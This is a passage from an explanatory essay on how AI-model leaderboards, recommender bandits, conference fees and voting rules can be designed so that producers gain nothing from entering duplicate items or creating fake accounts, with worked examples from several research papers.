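To prevent this, Liu and colleagues define an "affinity entropy" that takes the similarity of the choices into account. They measure similarity by payoffs, so two prompts are copies if they produce the same results for every pair of models. For exact copies, the version used in their experiments reduces to

1 − Σ m_c²,

where m_c is the total probability of family c. How a family divides its probability among its members makes no difference. The method starts from the mix with the highest affinity entropy, which gives every family equal probability, and gradually moves from there to an equilibrium.

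In their game, the prompt player gains by choosing prompts that separate the two models. A model's rating is the change in payoff that its player would get by always choosing it instead of following the equilibrium. With these ratings, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even after the researchers added 500 copies of the unfavourable prompts. The rankings changed when they selected the equilibrium by ordinary entropy instead. Gemini was both the judge and the top-ranked model, so its first place may partly reflect self-preference, but this doesn't explain why the copies changed one ranking and not the other.

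Deviation ratings don't require choosing an equilibrium. Marris and colleagues consider all joint plans, which are probability distributions over the combinations of the players' choices. For each model or prompt, they calculate how much a player would gain on average by always choosing it instead of following the plan. The algorithm finds the plans that make the largest of these gains as small as possible and fixes that value. It then does the same for the largest remaining gain, and so on until every choice has a value, which is its rating. Several plans may produce these same ratings, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm finds.

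A copy repeats a condition already on the list and adds new ways to divide the same probabilities. Neither changes which gains are possible, so the ratings stay the same. The proof covers games with any number of players. The calculation is a series of linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each with strengths on different tasks. Averages and Elo ratings gave nearly identical results, and both separated the four models.

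### Should a common question count more?

Ignoring repeated prompts helps prevent manipulation, but it discards information about demand. If half of a company's customers ask for help with spreadsheets, the company probably wants a model that is good at spreadsheets, and an average over real requests will favour one. An equilibrium rating gives these requests no extra weight for being common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but they consider it necessary on an open site where anyone can submit prompts.

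Equilibrium ratings can differ from averages even when there are no copies. Marris and colleagues rated 19 game-playing programs and a human on Atari video games. The human came 18th by average score but seventh by deviation rating, because people do relatively well at some games that are difficult for most of the programs. Adopting such a rating to guard against copies therefore also changes what counts as a good candidate.

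### Near-copies, cost and noise

The guarantees for equilibrium ratings cover only exact copies. Liu and colleagues also tested near-copies, made by adding random amounts between −0.01 and 0.01 to payoffs that range from −1 to 1. The equilibrium rankings changed gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts, while the Elo rankings became increasingly skewed. Because the differences were small and random, the test doesn't show what would happen if someone designed near-copies to exploit the method.

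Measuring similarity by payoffs requires no embeddings, but it does require a nearly complete table of results. With 17 models and 500 prompts, judging each pair of models eight times on each prompt takes 544,000 judgments. Marris and colleagues used LiveBench instead of Arena because Arena compares only two models on each prompt. Liu and colleagues report that, once the table exists, ordinary hardware can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts, but larger problems would be difficult. For a pool of eight ideas, the judging will probably take far more resources than the calculation.

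None of these methods removes the advantage that copies gain from a noisy judge. Suppose A and C are equally good, but A happens to win only 48% of its recorded votes against C, so C ranks first. A's producer then enters a copy that happens to win 54% against C and 51% against the original. The two versions of A have different rows in the payoff table, so the method doesn't treat them as copies. The equilibrium puts all its weight on the new copy, which moves A's producer into first place.

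The weighted fit has the same limitation. It reduces the influence of copies on other candidates' scores, but each copy still has its own score and its own chance of scoring too high by luck. Pooling the votes for all the copies into one rating would remove the extra chances. Procaccia and colleagues suggest something similar for answers with few comparisons, grouping them by common features before fitting. But the system has to recognise the copies before it can pool their votes.

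## Can entry rules make copying pointless without detecting it?

A system that can't detect copies may still have a record of who submitted each entry. Entry rules use the producer's name instead of the entry's content. If a producer gains nothing by entering the same idea twice, the system doesn't need to detect the copy.

### Quotas, fees and fresh scores

The simplest rule allows one entry per producer. In the earlier noisy-judge example, idea 2 then wins 24% of the time, and its producer cannot raise that to 51% by submitting four entries.

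A limit of one entry per producer hurts honest producers with several good ideas. Suppose a producer has three different ideas and can't tell which is best. The ideas' true quality and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the producer enters all three, the highest-scoring one is on average 0.60 points better than its typical idea, by Hu and Tang's formula. If it can enter only one, it loses this gain. A quota of three would avoid the loss, but the producer of idea 2 could fill it with copies and win 45% of the time.

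A fee per entry lets producers decide how many entries are worth paying for. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced such a fee at a large AI conference, mainly to reduce the load on its peer reviewers. Each submission to the 2026 conference costs 100 US dollars, but primary papers are free. IJCAI-ECAI's *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)* defines these as papers whose authors appear on no other submission. An author with two papers pays 200 dollars, because neither is primary.

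A fee deters copying only if it exceeds what a copy is worth. Suppose ten producers with equally good ideas compete for a $10,000 prize. A second entry raises one producer's chance from 10% to 18.2%, which is worth about $820. At $100 per entry, that producer would do best to enter 21 times. A fee high enough to stop this would also deter producers from entering a second, different idea, and it would weigh most on those with little money.

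Fresh scoring, which means judging the winner again on new data, corrects the inflated score but not the choice. If one of four entries of idea 2 wins by luck, its new score will be 6 on average, which is its true quality. The funder then has a more accurate estimate of the idea it chose, but it has already passed over the idea whose true quality is 7.

To change the outcome, the system has to score the alternatives again too. If the two highest-scoring entries go to a final with fresh scores, idea 2 still wins 45% of the time, because its copies take both places in 27% of cases. If each producer instead sends only its highest-scoring entry to the final, idea 2's chance of winning falls back to 24%. This requires a second round of judging, but a producer with three different ideas can still enter them all, and the first round helps to find its best one.

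None of these rules stops a producer from trying many wordings on its own copy of the judge model and entering the one that scores best. Fresh scoring doesn't help if the judge reacts to that wording the same way every time.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule for AI arenas that allows any number of entries. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank, and it has four steps:

1. Each producer ranks its own models from best to worst.
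2. The arena collects votes and fits Bradley–Terry strengths as usual.
3. The arena lowers a model's score if it exceeds the score of any model that the same producer ranked higher. The corrected score is thus the lowest among the model's own score and the scores of all the models above it on the producer's list.
4. The arena sorts all models by their corrected scores.

Suppose a producer enters two copies of one model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. Copy 1 scores 1190 and copy 2 scores 1210. Copy 2 may not score above copy 1, so the arena lowers it to 1190, and the producer's best score is 1190. Since the copies are identical, the opposite result was just as likely:

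| Copy 1 (ranked higher) | Copy 2 | Best score without the rule | Best score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1190 | 1210 | 1210 | 1190 |
| 1210 | 1190 | 1210 | 1210 |
| Average: 1200 | Average: 1200 | 1210 | 1200 |

Without the rule, the producer always benefits from whichever copy is luckier. The rule makes the producer name its favourite as copy 1 without knowing which copy will do better in the votes. The best score is then always copy 1's, and copy 1 is no luckier on average than a single entry.

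The rule has to use the lower score, not the average. Su (2022) proposed a similar scheme for peer review, in which authors rank their own papers and the system averages scores that contradict the ranking. In the example, averaging would give both copies 1200 in the first case and leave 1210 as the best score in the second. The producer's best score would then average 1205, so a copy would still add 5 points.

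Since none of a producer's models can score above the one it ranks first, only that model can win the overall leaderboard for the producer. For a prize with a single winner, such as the research grant, You-Rank-We-Rank works like a quota of one. A producer that can't tell which of its three ideas is best loses the same 0.60 points as under that quota. Unlike a quota, the rule keeps the other entries in the ranking, where they can still win narrower leaderboards. But it doesn't stop copies from filling a shortlist, because two copies with corrected scores of 1190 can both be shortlisted.

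#### What the rule guarantees

Hays and colleagues prove that entering each distinct model once is approximately a producer's best strategy, whatever the other producers do. For any small tolerance ε, if the arena has enough models and enough votes per pair, no other combination of copies raises the producer's expected payoff by more than ε. A payoff of 1 means winning every leaderboard the producer cares about. The result holds for any rankings the producers submit, even wrong ones.

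The guarantee is only approximate because copies still have a small new-competitor effect on the fitted strengths. According to the paper's summary, the possible gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. The lemma behind the proof adds a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of models. If a judge instead scores each entry alone, a copy doesn't affect other entries' scores, and its producer's chance of first place stays exactly the same.

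If producers rank their models correctly, the rule also can't increase the largest error in the scores, but it can still make individual scores less accurate. When a producer has several models of nearly equal quality, the one it ranks last gets the lowest of all their scores, which will usually be too low.

In the simulation based on Arena's published scores, a single copy had raised some models by about eight places. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, copies brought almost no gain on average, though some models in the middle of the table still rose by up to about two places. This test assumed that producers ranked their models correctly.

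Hays and colleagues also counted how many swaps of neighbouring models would turn each ranking into the true one. You-Rank-We-Rank needed fewer swaps than the ordinary ranking on all six leaderboards, often dozens fewer, and the gap grew with the number of copies. They then added errors to the producers' rankings, equivalent to between 30 and 400 swaps in a list of about 300 models. The rule was still more accurate in most of these tests and lost its advantage only when the number of swaps was about as large as the number of models.

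#### When do producers have a reason to misreport?

A producer may gain from a false ranking when it cares about several leaderboards. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, which anyone can download. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open model could win the leaderboard for open models, where its strongest rival scores 1205. The open model scores 1212, while the closed model, by bad luck, scores only 1185. If the company ranked the closed model first, as it should, the arena lowers the open model's score to 1185 and it loses. If the company ranked the open model first, that model keeps its 1212 and wins. The company loses nothing by ranking them falsely, because the closed model could not have won any leaderboard.

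With enough votes, bad luck of this size becomes rare and honest ranking is approximately the best strategy. But copies also gain little when there are many votes, so the rule is most useful when votes are few, which is when honest ranking is least certain to be the best strategy. The rule also penalizes mistakes, because a producer that wrongly ranks a weak model first pulls all its better models down to that model's level. More votes don't correct this.

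Hays and colleagues offer two variants to deal with these problems. The uncertainty-aware variant enforces the producer's order only between models whose confidence intervals overlap. For example, the order still applies to two models that score 1190 and 1210, each with a margin of 20 points. If more votes narrow the margins to 5 points, the arena ignores the order and keeps both scores. With unlimited votes, the final ranking is therefore correct whatever order the producers give. The guarantee against copying weakens by α, the accepted chance that some of the intervals are wrong.

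The within-leaderboard variant corrects the scores separately for each leaderboard. The closed model isn't on the open leaderboard, so it can't lower the open model's rank there. For producers that enter each model once, honest ranking is then the best strategy regardless of the number of votes. But the arena has to define every leaderboard explicitly, and the results can look inconsistent. In the example, the open model would rank above its rival on the open leaderboard but below it overall.

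A producer that doesn't know which of its models is best can use private tests to find out, as long as the public scores use fresh votes. Comparing a few models with each other takes far fewer votes than ranking the whole field.

Both the theory and the simulation assume that all models enter at the same time. On a real site, a producer could enter a copy, wait for its score, and then enter another copy ranked above it. The earlier copies' scores don't limit the new one's, so the producer can continue until a copy scores high by chance. Hays and colleagues point out this weakness but leave its solution to future work. Requiring new models to rank below old ones would prevent this, but it would also cap every real improvement at its predecessor's score.

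### Copies in recommender systems

A recommender system repeatedly chooses an item, such as a video or an advertisement, shows it to a user, and observes whether the user clicks. Each time, it can test an uncertain item or show the one that has done best so far. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines, and they call the items arms.

Upper-confidence-bound algorithms give each item the benefit of the doubt. In the standard version, UCB1, an item that has had n of the first t displays gets the index

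average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n).

The system shows the item with the highest index. The index's second term is an uncertainty bonus that falls with each display of the item and rises slowly between displays. The system therefore occasionally retries even an item with a poor record, in case the record was bad luck.

Every new copy starts without a record and gets the full bonus, even if the original has already had many trials. Suppose users click one item 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. By a rough calculation, UCB1 gives the weaker item about 90 of the first 10,000 displays. If its producer enters it ten times, the copies get about 900 displays in total. Copying helps the producer here because UCB1 gives each entry its own trials, so the gain doesn't depend on a lucky score.

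Shin and colleagues study producers that receive a fixed share of the rewards from their items. They prove that under UCB1, a producer can always raise its expected income by copying its whole set of items once more, however many copies it has already made. It needs no information about its own items or anyone else's to do this.

The system's regret is the reward it would have earned by always showing the best item, minus what it actually earned. With a good algorithm and a fixed set of items, regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of displays, T, so the loss per display approaches zero. When the number of weak entries reaches the order of T / ln T, regret can grow in proportion to T, in which case the loss per display no longer approaches zero.

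#### Choosing the producer first

One way to remove the incentive to copy is to pick a producer at random for each display and then choose among that producer's items, since a copy can't increase how often the system picks its producer. But weak producers keep their full share of displays forever. If five producers' best items have click rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the average click rate is at most 70%, which is at least 0.2 fewer clicks per display than always showing the best item.

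Shin and colleagues therefore propose Hierarchical UCB, or H-UCB, which uses the upper-confidence-bound rule twice. It first chooses a producer, using the average reward of all that producer's items together and the number of times it has chosen that producer. It then applies the same rule to the chosen producer's items. All of a producer's entries share its trials, so copies only make it harder to find the producer's best item. If each producer knows which of its items is best and enters only that one, regret is at most

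Σ (8/Δ_i) ln T + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_i,

where Δ_i is the gap between the best item overall and producer i's best item. The first sum leaves out producers with no gap. For the five producers above and a million displays, the bound is about 2,300 lost clicks, compared with 200,000 under random choice. It depends on the number of producers and not on the number of entries.

The proof shows that copying never helps a producer, but it may not hurt either. Shin and colleagues suggest a tiny registration fee to give producers a reason not to copy. The fee can be far lower than the 820 dollars in the earlier example because it doesn't have to outweigh any gain from copying.

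Some producers may copy their items anyway, out of carelessness or because they don't understand the rule. The paper offers a robust version, RH-UCB, which draws a limited random sample of each producer's entries and uses more displays to compare producers. It assumes that copies of a producer's best item make up at least some fixed share of that producer's entries. Regret then grows at most in proportion to √T ln T for a given set of items, and T^(3/4) ln T in the worst case. Without copying, the best achievable worst-case regret grows more slowly, in proportion to √T.

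Simulations with the same five click rates agree with the theory. The weakest producer's income rose almost in proportion to its number of copies under UCB1, but stayed the same under H-UCB and RH-UCB. The best producer gained less from copying under UCB1 than the weakest did, since the algorithm already showed its item most of the time. When the weakest producer made 1,000 copies, the system lost least with H-UCB.

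H-UCB did badly in another simulation, where each producer had one good item and two poor ones. Three producers copied everything 1,000 times, while the two best producers entered their good item 10 times and each poor item 100 times. H-UCB's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of displays, because the algorithm gave each producer too few trials to find 10 good entries among 210. RH-UCB found the best producer and its best item. H-UCB is therefore the better choice if the best producers don't copy, but RH-UCB is better if they might.

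#### Producers that don't know their best item

The original proof assumes that producers know how good their own items are. The 2021 paper says that this may not hold in practice, but that hierarchical algorithms should still discourage copying. Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi (2025), in *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents*, showed that this is wrong for H-UCB. If producers know only the probability distribution from which their items' quality is drawn, a producer can sometimes gain by copying, regardless of how many producers there are.

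Their counterexample starts with a single producer and two items. Each item is equally likely to be perfect, with a reward every time, or useless, with none. The producer doesn't know which is which and copies one of them at random. If both are perfect or both are useless, the copy makes no difference. If one is perfect and the other useless, one can follow UCB1's formula step by step over seven displays:

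| Entries | Rewards in seven displays |
|---|---|
| One perfect, one useless | 5 |
| Perfect item copied | 6 |
| Useless item copied | 5 |

Copying at random thus yields 5.5 rewards on average instead of 5. The algorithm returns to the useless item on the seventh display if there is no copy, but hasn't yet done so if either item is copied. Copying can increase rewards, but the gain in this example is small and depends on stopping at the right moment, so it is weak evidence of how much producers would gain in practice.

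The replacement algorithm tests items on a fixed schedule instead of adjusting after each result. In explore-then-commit, the system shows every item equally often and then stays with the one that has the best average. The 2025 paper applies this first to producers and then to each producer's items. After comparing the producers, the algorithm discards the records of individual items and tests the chosen producer's items again. Each producer's best strategy is then to enter every item exactly once, even if the producer doesn't know which of its items is best. This also benefits the system, which has access to all the items and doesn't depend on producers to choose among them.

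If n is the number of producers, L the largest number of distinct items any of them has, and Δ the smallest possible difference in quality between two items, regret grows at most in proportion to

n L³ √(T ln T) / Δ³.

The new bound is much closer to RH-UCB's than to H-UCB's, because H-UCB's grows only with ln T. The paper, however, describes the new bound as matching H-UCB's.

The required tests also take many displays. Each item needs at least (2/Δ²) L ln(2T) displays, and each producer needs L times that number. With five producers, three items each, quality differences of at least 0.1 and a million displays in total, comparing the producers alone takes about 130,000 displays. The designer also has to know Δ, although the paper outlines ways to relax this requirement. The proof covers only producers whose items all come from the same distribution. The problem is still open in general when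 a producer can tell that one item is more promising than another.

Neither paper covers producers that add items over time. As the 2021 paper notes, a producer could delete an item with a poor record and register it again as new.

### Producers with several identities

A producer that opens several accounts, which is called false-name manipulation or a Sybil attack, escapes most of these rules. A quota of one entry becomes one per account. In You-Rank-We-Rank, two copies from different accounts keep their scores of 1190 and 1210, and the higher one counts. H-UCB gives each account its own trials, as UCB1 does for each copy. A flat fee per entry still works, but IJCAI-ECAI's exemption depends on authors' names, so two papers under different names would both be free.

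Shin and colleagues assume that producers are hard to duplicate because registration requires proof of identity, such as a bank account. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) explains that many websites don't ask for this because users dislike giving such information and may leave. The alternatives it reviews are weaker. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out programs, don't stop a person from registering several times by hand. Limits on accounts per internet address have to be generous because many people may share one address. Links between users can reveal large groups of fake accounts, which tend to have few connections to real people.

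These measures can stop someone from creating thousands of accounts, but a few accounts are often enough to shift the choice. In the noisy-judge example, going from one entry to two raises idea 2's chance of winning about as much as going from four to eight.

#### What can a vote guarantee without identities?

The most pessimistic results concern voting. Under majority rule, one person who prefers A can outvote two who prefer B by creating two more accounts. A voting rule is false-name-proof if no one can gain by casting extra votes. Conitzer and Yokoo report that with two alternatives, essentially the best such rule elects an alternative if all votes agree and otherwise tosses a coin. Under this rule, if 100 people want A and one wants B, A wins only half the time.

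With more alternatives, even one that every voter ranks first often loses. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* identifies all rules that treat the alternatives equally and under which nobody gains by voting several times or by staying away. At best, such a rule draws two alternatives at random and applies the unanimity rule to them. With eight ideas, a unanimous favorite wins only if it is drawn, which happens 25% of the time. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no rule without randomness can meet all these conditions when voters may have any preferences.

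These theorems apply when the participants' own reports decide the result, as when a system returns the most common submitted answer. A judge that reads the entries adds information that fake accounts can't change, so a selection step can do much better than a coin toss. However, if the judge is noisy, each account's entry still gets a separate chance of a lucky score.

#### Costs and supermajorities

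Extra votes become less of a problem if each one costs something. Suppose voters choose between A and B, winning is worth 1 to a voter, and an extra vote costs 0.01. A tie gives A a 50% chance of winning, and each vote by which A leads adds one percentage point, up to 100%. An extra vote is then never worth more than it costs. A lead of 50 votes makes the result certain, and in a large electorate the lead will usually exceed 50. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, find the best rule of this kind for two alternatives, and its probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

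An auction also makes participants pay. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) describes selling a good to the highest bidder as a natural way to make fake accounts useless, and proves that alternatives are very limited unless the designer accepts a weaker, Bayesian guarantee. But an auction for a research grant would select the producer that pays most, whatever the quality of its idea. Fake names can also still help a bidder when several items are auctioned at once. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, Alice values a pair of items at 80 dollars and Bob values it at 100. In a standard auction where winners pay the lowest bid that would have won, Alice can bid 80 dollars for each item, using a different name for each, and get both for 40 dollars in total.

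Another approach protects the status quo by requiring a supermajority to change it. Suppose a share f of all votes is fake. A change backed by every fake vote and half of the real voters gets (1 + f)/2 of the votes, so the threshold must be higher than that to stop fake votes from imposing a change that most real voters oppose. With 20% fake votes, the threshold must be above 60%. Real voters hold a share of 1 − f and can reach the threshold on their own only if f is below one third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports this limit from work by Shahaf and colleagues, and *Safe Voting* (2020) extends the approach to elections where some real voters do not vote. A leaderboard could similarly replace its leader only when a challenger wins by a large margin, but this would favour established producers.

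#### Checking only some identities

A system doesn't have to verify everyone. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking only whether selected groups of reports come from different people, and discarding some of those reports if they don't. For example, if A beats B by 60 votes to 40, confirming that 41 of A's votes came from different people is enough, because A would then have won even if all 40 votes for B were real.

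Designers can also estimate how much the remaining fake accounts matter. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* treats the number of accounts per voter as random, with a distribution that depends on the protective measures. Suppose 110 people support A and 90 support B, and each person has 1.5 accounts on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A's expected lead is 30 votes with a standard deviation of about 14, so A wins about 98% of the time. The estimate fails if one side creates more accounts per person than the other, as a determined producer would.

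For a single prize, the operator can wait and investigate only the winner. In the noisy-judge example, a producer that enters idea 2 from four accounts wins 51% of the time, compared with 24% from one. If the operator withholds the prize whenever it discovers the extra accounts, it has to catch about 53% of such winners to make the scheme unprofitable. An added penalty, such as a ban from later rounds, would lower that rate.
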